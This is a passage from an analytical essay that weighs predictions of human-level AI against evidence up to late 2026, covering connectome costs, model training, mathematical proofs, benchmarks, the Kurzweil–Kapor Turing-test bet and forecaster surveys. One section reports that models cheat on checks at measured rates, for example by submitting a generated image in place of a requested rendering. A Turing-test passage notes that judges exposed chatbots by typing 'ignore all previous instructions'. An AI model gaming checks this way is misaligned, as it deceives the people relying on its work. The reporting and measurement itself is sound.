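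At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse's connectome would cost $7 billion and a human's $8.6 trillion. The actual costs would probably be higher, because the $100 figure comes from young fish, whose neurons are shorter and easier to trace than those of mammals. The cost would have to halve about thirteen times for a human brain to be mapped for $1 billion. At the average pace since 1986, that would take until 2094, which would support Allen and Greaves's argument. If total costs instead fell as fast as the labor of mapping fly neurons did between 2018 and 2021, it would happen before 2035. The average since 1986 is probably too slow, because AI now does most of the tracing, but the faster rate measures only labor, which is just part of the cost.

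Even a complete map of the brain would not show what each neuron does, which is the problem that held back work on the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to mapping a mammal's brain, since researchers can take their time imaging dead tissue, but they expect recording every neuron in a living brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would have to learn from worms, fish and flies how to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, and then hope that the same rules hold in people.

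Copying a human brain by 2045 would require all of this to happen within nineteen years. That seems unlikely, more because of the amount of measurement required than because of an ever-growing need for theory. A full scientific understanding of human thought by then seems no more likely. Allen and Greaves were therefore probably right about two of their three routes, so their conclusion depends on whether anyone can build an equivalent from scratch.

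## Machine intelligence built without a model of the brain

In 2011, Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone could soon build an equivalent of the brain from scratch. They could point to AI programs that did one thing well and nothing else. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill at any other game. They expected people who tried to build a mind without copying a brain to run into the same complexity, because they would still have to work out how thinking works.

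Cannon disputed this within days. He wrote that it is a mistake to bet against the singularity just because people will take a long time to understand their brains. Scanning, the alternative he had in mind, is still far off for human brains. But his point also applies to any other process that can produce intelligence without a designer who understands it, and evolution is one such process.

People who make this argument often compare brains with birds. Airplanes fly faster than any bird, though they have no feathers and don't flap. Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated designs even where a simple one would work nearly as well. A bird's wing also has to meet requirements that an airplane's doesn't, such as growing from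 an egg and healing after an injury. The comparison shows that the brain's complexity doesn't rule out a simple design for intelligence, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

The essay *brains planes blimps and algorithms* draws a different lesson from the same history. The Wright brothers studied birds at length and developed simple models of lift, which they tested in wind tunnels. They needed some biology, but far less than a complete account of how birds work.

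### How training replaces a theory of the mind

Engineers start a language model with a general-purpose network of simple units. Nothing in its design is specific to grammar, arithmetic or people. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by weights, which set the strength of the connections, then adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the network's first output is gibberish.

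The engineers then give the network a prediction task. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units of text are often parts of words.) A formula called the loss measures how bad the prediction was:

loss = −ln(probability given to the word that actually came next)

The loss is 4.6 if the network gave that word a probability of 1%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and zero if it gave 100%. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the correct words.

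Next comes the adjustment. A method called backpropagation, which Psychiatric Times (2026) outlines for doctors, works backwards through the network and calculates how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The computer then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose a network has a single weight, 0.5, and multiplies its input by it. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the output is 1 and the loss, measured as the square of the error, is 4. The slope of the loss is −8, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.4, to 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the loss 1.44. More steps bring the weight close to 1.5, which gives the right answer. Training a large model repeats this process with hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of words.

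A network trained to predict text can learn skills such as arithmetic, as well as which words go together. For example, the number after "17 × 24 =" should be 408. A network can memorize the answers to common multiplication problems, but it can reduce its prediction error on the rest only if its weights come to perform multiplication. Training keeps whatever weights do this, whether or not any engineer could have thought of them.

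The last stage is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. TIME described OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as among the first language models to use this method on a large scale. Imitation alone would tie a model closely to what people have written, but reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof that nobody has written before.

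Engineers can train a model without knowing how people think. They need a way to recognize a good answer, which is much easier to find than an explanation of human thought, at least in mathematics and programming. The complexity brake may well slow scientists who are trying to explain the mind, but it doesn't stop a model's training loss from falling. Training is limited by data, computing power and reliable ways to check answers.

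The success of AI models hasn't brought much understanding of why they work. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020), researchers didn't know why either brains or AI models work as well as they do. That is still largely true of the models. Allen and Greaves were therefore right that understanding comes slowly, but they wrongly thought it had to come before machine intelligence could be built.

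### What the networks owe to the brain

The idea of networks of simple units comes from neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of simplified neurons in 1943, and in 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that brains learn by changing the strength of connections. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. Their work inspired a layered network that Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980, a forerunner of the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Much of reinforcement learning derives from psychologists' studies of how animals respond to rewards.

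Language models leave out most of what neuroscientists have learned about the brain. Their units don't fire spikes, have no dendrites and don't release neuropeptides. They are trained by backpropagation, which needs precise information about errors to travel backwards through the network, and nobody has shown that brains use it. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Language models are also trained on far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime. A single B200 chip, used to run such models, draws about 1,000 watts, some fifty times as much as a brain.

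This conflicts with Kurzweil's expectation that brain research would supply the software. AI Impacts quotes him as calling understanding that software "even more critical" than having the hardware. Neural networks were inspired by the brain, but the ideas they borrowed were decades old when he wrote his book, and the yearly doubling of brain-scan data that he counted on contributed almost nothing.

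Kurzweil's forecast held up better than his argument for it because faster computers also helped with the software. The winning network of 2012 used backpropagation, a method from the 1980s or earlier, on two graphics cards made for video games. Kurzweil treated hardware and software as separate problems that brain research would bring together. In practice, cheap computing let engineers search for the software automatically. That supports his general view that computing power would bring machine intelligence within decades, and it counts strongly against Allen and Greaves. It doesn't support the year 2029, which he got from a timetable for modeling regions of the brain.

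### Hundreds of proofs in one evening

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one unreleased model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns what problems computers can solve even approximately, and a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same simple prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. The model evidently failed at most of the problems, since it produced about 18 manuscripts for every 100, but the manuscripts covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking by importance. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that on October 26 the company added a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little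 space a turning needle can sweep out.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to prove it but improved a related result. Alpöge then spent about six weeks on the problem with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that he chose which approaches to explore, that Claude far surpassed him towards the end, and that he doesn't yet understand the whole proof. Experts had not expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

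In a blog post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that week felt much as he had always imagined the start of a singularity. A new theorem about quantum computing would have been one of the top results of 2025, he wrote, but in 2026 he had to remind himself that it had happened. He hoped this would be only "a singularity for our little corner of the world".

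Progress in programming has been steadier. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates of the task length, in human working time, at which models succeed half the time:

| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
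| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length of tasks that models could complete grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every five months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

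OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to expose narrow skills. The test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The chess programs of 2011 could not do this, so brittleness is no longer a good reason to call AI research far from its goal.

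### Work without an answer key

Current models can't yet do the full range of intellectual work that human-level AI requires, although Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI was here.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a similar test with jobs from freelancing websites. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best models now do passable work on about a fifth of these jobs, up from 2.5% a year earlier.

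The contrast with the mathematics makes sense given how the models learn. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. No program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing, and the answer may take years to arrive, so reinforcement learning has little feedback to use.

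In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's software figures require success only half the time, which he considers a low bar. He also credits much of the recent progress to tools that engineers attach to the models, such as programs that run and check code. He may be right, but those tools were not based on brain science either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. On tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so trying again would often not have helped.

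In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares such benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He concludes that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

Training models on checks creates another weakness, because a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the job. For instance, an agent might submit a picture from an image generator when the client asked for a three-dimensional rendering. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models cheat in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases in Gray Swan's scenarios but 11% on the Center for AI Safety's test, so the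 rates depend heavily on the situations chosen.

Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that even low rates of cheating matter, because agents get many chances to cheat in a working day. If an agent gets 20 independent chances a day, a rate of 0.8% means it cheats at least once on 15% of days, and a rate of 4.1% means it does so on 57% of days.

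AI developers lack data on physical work. The internet holds trillions of words but few recordings of how hands move when making a bed. Figure's household robots depended heavily on the company's data on human behavior and still failed in nearly half of their trials.

By December 2026, AI exceeds most or all people in several fields but falls short of an ordinary employee in others, so it is neither human-level AI nor the superhuman intelligence of Good and Vinge. Allen and Greaves's premise concerns 2045, so it isn't strictly refuted, but with nineteen years to go it looks very weak. The best remaining argument for it is that training may never work well where nobody can check the answers. That problem has nothing to do with the complexity of the brain, and the jump from 2.5% to a fifth of freelance jobs in a year suggests that it is at least partly solvable.

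### A $20,000 bet on a conversation

In 2002, Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*.

A committee of three people, one for each side and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human opponents for the machine. Each judge chats by text with all four candidates for two hours each, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Candidates may invent their life stories. The machine has to meet two conditions:

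1. At least two of the three judges say it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The rules also exclude anyone who uses machines to enhance their intelligence, even machines outside the body. A judge can't ask a chatbot for help spotting the machine, and a human opponent can't use one to answer.

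The ranking makes the test hard even for a perfect imitation. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart, rank them at random and name the lowest as the machine, the machine meets both conditions in 36 cases out of 64, or about 56% of trials. A session has at least three trials, and the committee will have to decide how to combine them because the rules don't specify a method. If one pass is enough, a perfect imitation passes a three-trial session 92% of the time, but if it must pass all three trials, it succeeds only 18% of the time.

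*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), by two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reports the first AI system to pass a standard three-party version of the test. Participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its games, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23%.

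| | Jones and Bergen's study | Kurzweil and Kapor's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Up to five minutes with both at once | Two hours with each candidate |
| Judges | Students and paid online participants | Three people chosen by a committee |
| Human opponents | One | Three |
| Standard | Judges can't reliably pick out the human | Machine fools two judges and matches two people in rank |

GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without that role, it won 36% of its games. The judges also made the test easier by making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", and an expert with two hours could try this many times. They were also often right when they picked as the human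 the candidate who didn't know something any AI should know. This supports Kurzweil's view that a machine has to hide its abilities in order to pass.

Kurzweil has been careful about such claims before. When the organizers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he rejected the claim and published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). Forecasters on the website Metaculus give an 85% chance that a machine will pass the bet's test before 2030 (Barnett, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

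The bet will be weaker evidence about human-level AI than Kurzweil hoped. Language models learn by predicting what people write, so a test of imitation suits them unusually well. A model could pass the test and still be unable to learn a job over six months. It could also fail because of a few telltale phrases, even if it did most office work better than the judges.

### Where the brain's complexity still matters

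Training helps much less when the goal is to model the brain. To copy a particular person's brain, researchers have to measure that brain, and text from the internet can't replace the measurements. A network that predicts what neurons will do can likewise learn only from recordings of them. The success of AI therefore doesn't undermine Allen and Greaves's pessimism about brain emulation, except to the extent that AI speeds up the research.

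Kurzweil's plan to merge people with machines by connecting their brains to cloud computers faces a similar difficulty. Learning systems have already removed the need for some of the understanding required to read signals from the brain. The speech interfaces of 2023 used networks trained on brain activity recorded while a patient tried to say sentences shown on a screen. Because the researchers knew which words the patient was attempting, the networks could learn to turn that activity into words without anyone first working out how the brain encodes speech.

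Sending thoughts into the brain is much harder to learn this way. If a device is meant to give someone an idea they could not have had alone, researchers have no sentence on a screen to check the pattern of spikes against, and trial and error in a living person's brain is slow and dangerous. They would need a far better theory of how the brain represents ideas, or a great many volunteers.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil defined the singularity he forecasts for 2045 by how far people will have expanded their own minds. Machines could surpass people well before then while human brains stay as they are. That would be the event Vinge forecast, but Kurzweil's merger of people with machines would still depend on advances in brain science.

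## How past predictions of human-level AI have fared

Some people who have no view about brains or computer chips still doubt Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. AI researchers have promised human-level machines before, by dates now long past, and these critics expect the new predictions to fail too.

Herbert Simon, whose forecast of a computer chess champion was off by 29 years, also made the best-known prediction of human-level AI. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". In 1985, the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which followed hand-written rules in narrow fields such as checking orders for computer parts.

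Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell jokes, was three to eight years away. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. If the quotation was accurate, he had shortened his forecast from a generation to at most eight years, and that deadline passed in 1978.

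Simon had some evidence for his optimism. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had written a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Few people could prove such theorems, so it seemed natural to expect that machines would soon do the things everyone can do.

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of storage could imitate a person well enough that an average judge, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from the person. An ordinary home computer had about that much memory in 2000, but no program had met Turing's standard by then. GPT-4.5 easily beat it in 2025, so his predicted date was up to 25 years too early.

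### Ninety-five predictions

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts may be famous because they failed, so they could be a poor guide to forecasts in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

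Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the year itself if someone gave a year with a 50% chance. When people predicted a machine somewhat below or above human level and gave no other date, he used their date unchanged. He also marked each forecaster as an expert, such as an AI researcher, or a non-expert, such as a journalist.

The experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common horizon was 16 to 25 years, which appeared in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala suspected that people like this range because it makes their work seem relevant but lets them retire before anyone can prove them wrong. They called the cluster weak evidence of this preference, which is fair, since about two thirds of the expert predictions gave some other horizon.

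The coding also puts some forecasts in the cluster that don't really belong there. Armstrong's rules convert Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 to the year 2017, 24 years after he wrote, although Vinge allowed for anything from 12 to 37 years.

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had already failed. Their time horizons were similar to those of the rest, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors. But this comparison uses only the time horizons, so a prediction of "twenty years" made in 1965 would look the same as one made in 2009, even if the second turned out to be right.

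Armstrong and Sotala also doubted the experts because nobody can practice this kind of forecasting. Psychologists have found that experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades. Managers can estimate fairly well how long work will take if it mostly needs effort, but nobody can schedule new insights. Armstrong and Sotala criticized forecasters who said AI would arrive when computers reached the speed of a brain, because these forecasters rarely showed that no new insight was needed.

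Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They were right about that, but the proof of November 2026 surprised experts by coming so early. Unpredictable insights can arrive earlier than forecast as well as later.

AI Impacts later cleaned up the data, as described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that weren't really about general AI, and added a few others, which left 65. It also interpreted the predictions differently, separating years when the forecaster thought AI was still less likely than not ("AI will not be here by 2080") from years when they thought it was more likely than not ("we will certainly have it by 2100"). The median dates were 2033 for the first kind and 2037 for the second.

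All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Simon and his contemporaries were therefore probably more optimistic than later forecasters, and their record exaggerates how badly later forecasters should do.

AI Impacts compared people who volunteered a prediction in public with similar people who answered surveys. The surveys gave dates about a decade later on average, with individual comparisons ranging from two years earlier to 23 years later. This may be because people with exciting news have more reason to publish it. Specialists in general AI were also more optimistic. The median date in their predictions since 2000 was 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. They may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they already expected success.

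### The Maes–Garreau law

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed that people tend to predict that the technologies they hope for will arrive just within their own lifetimes. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. In the case of AI, forecasters may be hoping that a superintelligent machine will arrive in time to save them from dying.

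Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. If the law held, most of the predicted dates should have fallen near the end of the forecaster's life. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's estimated death.

The law also implies that young people should name more distant dates than old people. If both expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old would put AI about fifty years away and a 60-year-old about twenty. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between people's ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be, which is practically zero.

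Kurzweil fits the law fairly well. He was 51 when he named 2029 in 1999, and an American man of that age could then expect to live until about 2026. But his case is weak evidence for the law because most of his colleagues don't fit it, and his motives have no bearing on whether the date is right.

### Always twenty years away

A different habit is to keep the horizon constant. If forecasters always put human-level AI twenty years away, they predict 1985 in 1965, 2005 in 1985 and 2025 in 2005. The predicted date moves a year later every year and is never reached. If forecasters keep the same date, as Kurzweil has, the horizon shrinks as the date approaches. If they learn that progress is faster than they thought, they move the date earlier.

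AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and the number of years it gave until human-level AI, so people in different decades tended to look about equally far ahead. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, a short period for such a test.

Forecasters can repeatedly push back the date of human-level AI without being wrong. Suppose it depends on a lucky discovery with a 3.4% chance each year. The median wait is then twenty years, and it is still twenty years after a decade without the discovery, because past failures don't change the odds. A forecaster who kept saying "twenty years" would be right every time. With those odds, though, there was only about a one-in-eight chance of getting from 1965 to 2026 without the discovery. Assuming a constant yearly chance also makes sense only if the work done in the meantime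 brings nobody any closer.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Repeated surveys are a better test than scattered statements because they ask similar people the same question. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four, according to the organization's *FAQ*. She asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which she defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That definition sets a higher bar than human-level AI. She asked them to assume that science would continue without a major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

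She asked other participants when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results of the first three rounds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives those of the fourth, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

| Survey taken | 50% chance for all tasks | Years ahead | 50% chance for all occupations |
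|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The date by which the researchers expected AI to do all tasks hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, so their horizon shortened as the years passed. The date then moved 18 years earlier in two and a half years, to 2042. A constant horizon of 45 years would have put it at 2069 by 2024. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their date even further. Their median for a general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

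The predicted dates for automating all occupations have been less stable. Between 2016 and 2022 they moved 28 years later, far more than the six years that had passed, before they too moved earlier.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Researchers in 2024 had returned to roughly the same forecast, though the earlier survey asked different people and used a different definition.

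The gap between the two columns of dates is a reason to distrust both. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation. Yet the surveyed researchers expected machines to reach the occupation milestone 56 to 104 years after the task milestone. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain this. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have reminded them of difficulties.

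Even the wording of the question about odds affected the forecasts. In 2023, the 50% chance of human-level AI was 17 years away according to people asked to name the year it would be reached, but 34 years away according to people asked for the chance by fixed years. The 24 years in the table combine both groups' answers.

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers how far their own field had come, as Hanson had asked Linden about brain science. Each person estimated what share of the way to human-level performance the field had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median estimate implied 19 more years. This fairly concrete method roughly agrees with the direct forecast, which is reassuring, though each person still had to guess how much progress human-level performance would require.

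The 2024 survey is already out of date, and its forecasts may have been too cautious even when AI Impacts carried it out. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. A sceptic could also point out that the survey's horizon of 18 years falls within the range of 16 to 25 years where older predictions clustered. If the next few surveys also give 18 years, researchers will have repeated the old habit of predicting human-level AI a fixed number of years away.

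### How the milestones of 2016 turned out

The 2016 survey also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. Alexander graded those predictions in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. The researchers had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about another six, and only one result fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of. They correctly predicted the year in which AI would write a passable high-school history essay.

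Researchers answered the same questions much less accurately in 2022. Nine achievements came earlier than they expected and none came later. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years. They also expected that no computer would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although one had already beaten top professionals in 2019. The table adds results since Alexander wrote.

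| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
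| Match the top students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove new theorems as hard as those in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

The researchers' forecast for proving theorems was about forty years too late, and their forecast for laundry was at least five years too early. The Riemann proof goes far beyond what the survey asked for. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. So the experts misjudged the order of events even more than the overall pace. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected machines to reach the milestones and the actual order.

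Alexander also found that between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved back three years. That is half as far as it would have moved if forecasters had kept placing the milestone the same number of years away. He suspects that people who have no idea when something will happen choose a number of years that makes it sound hard but possible. For human-level AI, he says, that number is thirty. He calls this Platt's law, after Charles Platt, whom Vinge had cited in 1993.

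More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

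Forecasters' accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who will be right over ten. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the events of 2025 about equally well. The two groups seem to agree on how fast AI test scores will rise but disagree about how much that will change the world.

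### The forecasts of 2026

Among well-known company leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has changed his forecast for AGI the most. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May, and two to three years away in October. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his January definition of AGI, which requires all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity to produce a theory like general relativity or a new style of art, as well as the physical skill of an athlete. He said then that current systems were "nowhere near". Marcus accepts that definition and expects no AGI this decade.

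The shift would be easier to trust if Hassabis had said which of those abilities AI had come closer to since January. According to Tom's Guide, he has acknowledged that he speaks urgently partly to make governments and economists take the subject seriously.

His colleague Shane Legg has not moved his date. At the end of 2011, Legg announced on his blog a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he stood by it in 2023, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He got the idea from an earlier book by Kurzweil, which convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Most researchers then thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it was possible at all, as ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) recounts. In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with the forecast, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder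 warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Legg's predicted date has therefore gone from about seventeen years away to two, which is the opposite of the old habit. But he now applies the date to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI, which includes exceptional scientific and artistic work, three to six years after that. Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's full AGI, so the two disagree by several years even though both mention 2028.

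The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI and hire the best researchers in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive work will exist before 2028. That would be superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense, more than two years before the end of his window. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

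Forecasts by Lifland and colleagues have been unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that members of the group pushed their dates later during 2025, then brought them closer in 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said that their forecasts had hardly changed and that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace in the group's scenario. METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect from AI below 4%, and the group could not say why with any confidence. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes Lifland as moving the median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi agrees that the date should be earlier but thinks 2027 is less than 50% likely.

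Forecasters are right to change a forecast when important evidence appears. But METR's estimate is rough and covers only one company, so a date that moved three years because of it could easily move back.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel polled in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

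| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | Typical human cognitive tasks | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
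| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The panel's milestone is broader than an AI researcher or Legg's minimal AGI, and it comes much later because AI must surpass professionals in every occupation, including the one where this takes longest. If each of ten occupations independently had a 90% chance of meeting this standard by 2035, the chance that all ten would meet it is only 35%. The chances are not really independent, since one advance can help with many occupations, but requiring all of them still delays the milestone. Requirements about price and commercial release add further delay, as does waiting for a majority of the panel to agree.

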